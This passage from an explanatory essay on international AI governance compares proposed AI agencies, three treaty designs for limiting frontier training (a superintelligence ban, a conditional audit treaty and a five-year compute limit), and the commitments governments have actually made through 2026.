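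Others have used the IAEA comparison, or proposed their own international AI body, with very different powers in mind. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) would extend standards, licensing and liability to the global level. Their organisation would certify governments instead of inspecting companies. To be certified, a government would have to enforce the international standards at home and restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. Like the original nuclear bargain, this offers access in return for restraint, but the access is to markets for AI products instead of nuclear reactors.

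Some proposals go much further than the IAEA. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews several that would let only a joint international laboratory build models above a certain size, including one that calls the laboratory the Multinational AGI Consortium. This is closer to the international ownership in the Baruch Plan than to the IAEA, and it would face a similar difficulty to the Baruch Plan because the leading country would have to hand over its advantage.

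In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Chesterman and Hall (2026) propose a far milder International Artificial Intelligence Agency. It would collect evidence, support common standards for safety tests and incident reports, and help governments learn to regulate, but it would not license every model. A coalition of willing countries could start it without a universal treaty and without waiting for the United States or China. The agency would do some of the IAEA's technical and advisory work, but it would not have the safeguards inspectors most people associate with the IAEA.

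A year earlier, Chesterman wrote that there was no political appetite for anything remotely as elaborate as the IAEA, so a modest agency makes sense as a first step. But advice would not stop a government that meant to do harm. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) gives the example of a nation that instructs an AI system to develop new biological weapons. A coalition without the United States and China would also have no authority over most of the leading developers.

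In July 2026 Altman instead called for a "simple framework" built around an American-led forum. Chesterman and Hall complain that his article did not mention the UN. The Carnegie Endowment predicts a "regime complex", a patchwork of institutions that each handle part of the problem, rather than a single agency.

### Three treaty designs

Three proposals are detailed enough to compare with the older treaties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a November 2025 draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Scholefield and colleagues propose letting developers continue as long as their models pass audits. Finke assumes a compute limit is in place and asks how it should end.

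| | Superintelligence ban | Conditional treaty | Five-year limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Large training runs, research on better training methods, and unmonitored groups of more than 16 H100 chips | Development of models above a compute threshold | Compute used to train a model |
| What triggers the limit | Size: approval above 10²² FLOP, a ban above 10²⁴ | A finding by AI safety institutes that a model poses unacceptable risk | Size, with the figure left open |
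| Who verifies | American and Chinese inspectors, a technical body and intelligence agencies | Safety institutes and accredited auditors, perhaps with international inspectors | Left to other proposals |
| How states leave | Twelve months' notice, during which they give up their large chip clusters | No exit clause | Four months' notice after extraordinary events |
| Main historical models | NPT and IAEA safeguards; the space treaty's one-year notice | Nuclear safety audits; inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention | 1985 ozone convention; exit clauses in the NPT and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty |

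Under the proposed ban, the United States and China would form an Executive Council that acts only when both agree. If a Brazilian university wanted to train a model with 10²³ FLOP, an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve the run in writing, on site, and the university could use only methods from an approved list. Runs below 10²² FLOP, which sixteen H100s could complete in about a week, would need no permission.

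Because each member has a veto, this council is more like the UN Security Council than the IAEA's Board of Governors, to which the draft compares it. The Board can approve projects by majority vote. The veto also weakens inspection, because a surprise visit to a suspected site would need the council's consent. The United States and China could each block a visit to its own territory. The draft takes the idea of surprise visits from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a visit goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council votes to stop it. Observers in Antarctica need nobody's permission. The draft partly makes up for its weaker inspections with continuous monitoring of declared sites, protection for whistleblowers, and a promise by countries not to interfere with each other's spy satellites.

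The draft keeps the Outer Space Treaty's one-year notice for withdrawal but adds conditions that, according to its commentary, go beyond those in earlier treaties. The departing state would have to cite extraordinary events, and then disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or send them abroad. If it later tried to build superintelligence, other countries could sabotage or bomb its data centres. The commentary cites the 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent, which is discouraging because inspectors have still not returned to the bombed sites.

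The main objection to the draft is that neither Washington nor Beijing would sign it. The draft argues that leaders would act if they understood the danger, because even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is unacceptable. It also sets out stages that begin with joint declarations and shared information. These stages are sensible, but the argument about extinction will persuade only governments that believe the risk is that high. Another objection is that tracking researchers and chips would help authoritarian governments. The draft argues that superintelligence controlled by a few company leaders would concentrate power far more.

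The conditional treaty would ask less of states that are unsure how dangerous AI is. Scholefield and colleagues leave the compute threshold to the national safety institutes because earlier proposals differed ten-thousandfold, from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. The institutes would test models above the threshold during development, and auditors would check the company's security and safety culture. The safety culture checks are borrowed from nuclear power, where IAEA teams visit plants, read their procedures and interview staff. If an institute found an unacceptable risk, the government would have to make the developer pause.

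This depends on tests that nobody yet knows how to make reliable. Britain's institute has warned that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues accept this and propose combining tests with other evidence, including a structured argument from the developer that the risks are low enough. They would start with security audits, which are routine in other dangerous industries. The audits would improve safety even if the tests stayed imperfect, but an institute still would not know when the evidence justified stopping a project worth billions of dollars.

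The treaty also relies on national supervision, a weakness it shares with the space treaty. The home country's institute might be the only one with the security clearance to examine a model closely, so other governments would have to trust its verdict on its own country's leading AI company. The recommendations also do not explain how a state could leave. Under the general law of treaties, which Finke quotes, a treaty that does not mention withdrawal usually does not allow it. Governments would almost certainly insist on an exit clause.

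Finke examined the exit terms of eight earlier arms control and environmental regimes. The terms let a dissatisfied member leave, but none set conditions for declaring success and ending the whole treaty. This is a serious gap for AI, because a permanent limit would forgo large benefits if the technology became safe.

Finke's solution adapts the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which governments agreed to study damage to the ozone layer before agreeing on any cuts. AI develops too fast for that order, so Finke would impose the limit first and decide later when to relax it. A new organisation would have five years to propose conditions for relaxing it, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members could not agree by then, they could extend the limit for two years or let it end.

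The four months' notice is based on how long data centres take to build. Finke assumes that China and the NATO countries join but that some other country might still catch up. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member that saw an outsider start building could leave in time to stay ahead. The draft ban has a longer notice period because the notice there protects everyone else from the country that leaves.

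Finke acknowledges the main objection to a fixed term, which is that companies would spend its last months preparing a burst of training. Members could extend the limits to cover such preparations, but this would make the agreement harder to enforce. Exit clauses also have a mixed record. The United States used one to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT is still disputed.

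All three designs need cooperation from countries that do not lead in AI. Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and benefit-sharing the most promising ways to win it. Benefit-sharing is the part of these proposals most like the seabed regime. That regime's history suggests that a treaty should promise poorer countries a share of the profits but not fix percentages while nobody can estimate what the profits will be.

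### What governments have agreed

No government has accepted an international ceiling on training or foreign inspection of its AI companies. The main commitments so far are much weaker.

| Commitment | Date | What it does | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention on AI | 2024 | Protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Binding on states that ratify it, once in force |
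| US–China statement on nuclear weapons | November 2024 | Affirms human control over the decision to use them | Political promise |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Set up August 2025 | Assesses evidence | Advice only |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | First session July 2026 | Brings together governments, companies and others | Talks only |
| US–China dialogue on "super intelligence" | September 2026 | Sets up regular talks and a channel for reporting incidents | Talks and information only |
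| US–China understanding on military AI | November 2026 | Keeps humans involved in military decisions | Political promise |
| Decision on autonomous weapons | November 2026 | Starts work on a text | Undecided |

Scholefield and colleagues describe the Council of Europe's convention as the first legally binding international treaty on AI. It excludes national defence and sets no limit on how powerful a model may become, so it does little about the dangers that the three treaty designs address.

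The two UN bodies, the panel and the Dialogue, come from the Global Digital Compact, which member states adopted in September 2024. Guterres had supported an international agency, but the Compact did not mention one. Neither body can inspect anybody or set limits. The Dialogue's advantage is that every country can take part. An earlier UN report found that the G7 countries belonged to all the most prominent international AI initiatives it examined, while more than a hundred countries belonged to none.

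Talks and non-binding statements can lead to a treaty, as the UN resolutions of 1963 did for space. But by then the superpowers had already agreed on the main points, whereas governments have not yet agreed which AI systems, if any, to forbid.

The United States and China have come closest to agreement on military uses. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The draft superintelligence agreement calls this an "agreement restricting AI control over nuclear weapons systems", which makes it sound firmer than it was, because it had no means of verification. The November 2026 understanding covers many more decisions but in vaguer terms, since a human could be "involved" by approving each strike or only by switching the system on.

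A wide group of governments has agreed to start writing rules on only one subject, autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. They decided this in Geneva on 21 November 2026, after thirteen years of discussion. The Science Diplomat (November 2026) reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* that experts have two years to produce a text. Governments have not decided whether the text will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

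The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members in 1995 banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army was known to have used them in battle. The superintelligence draft cites that ban as a precedent for stopping a dangerous technology early. Autonomous weapons will be harder to restrict because armed forces already use drones that can home in on a target by themselves. The Convention's members also decide by consensus, so either the United States or Russia could block a binding text.
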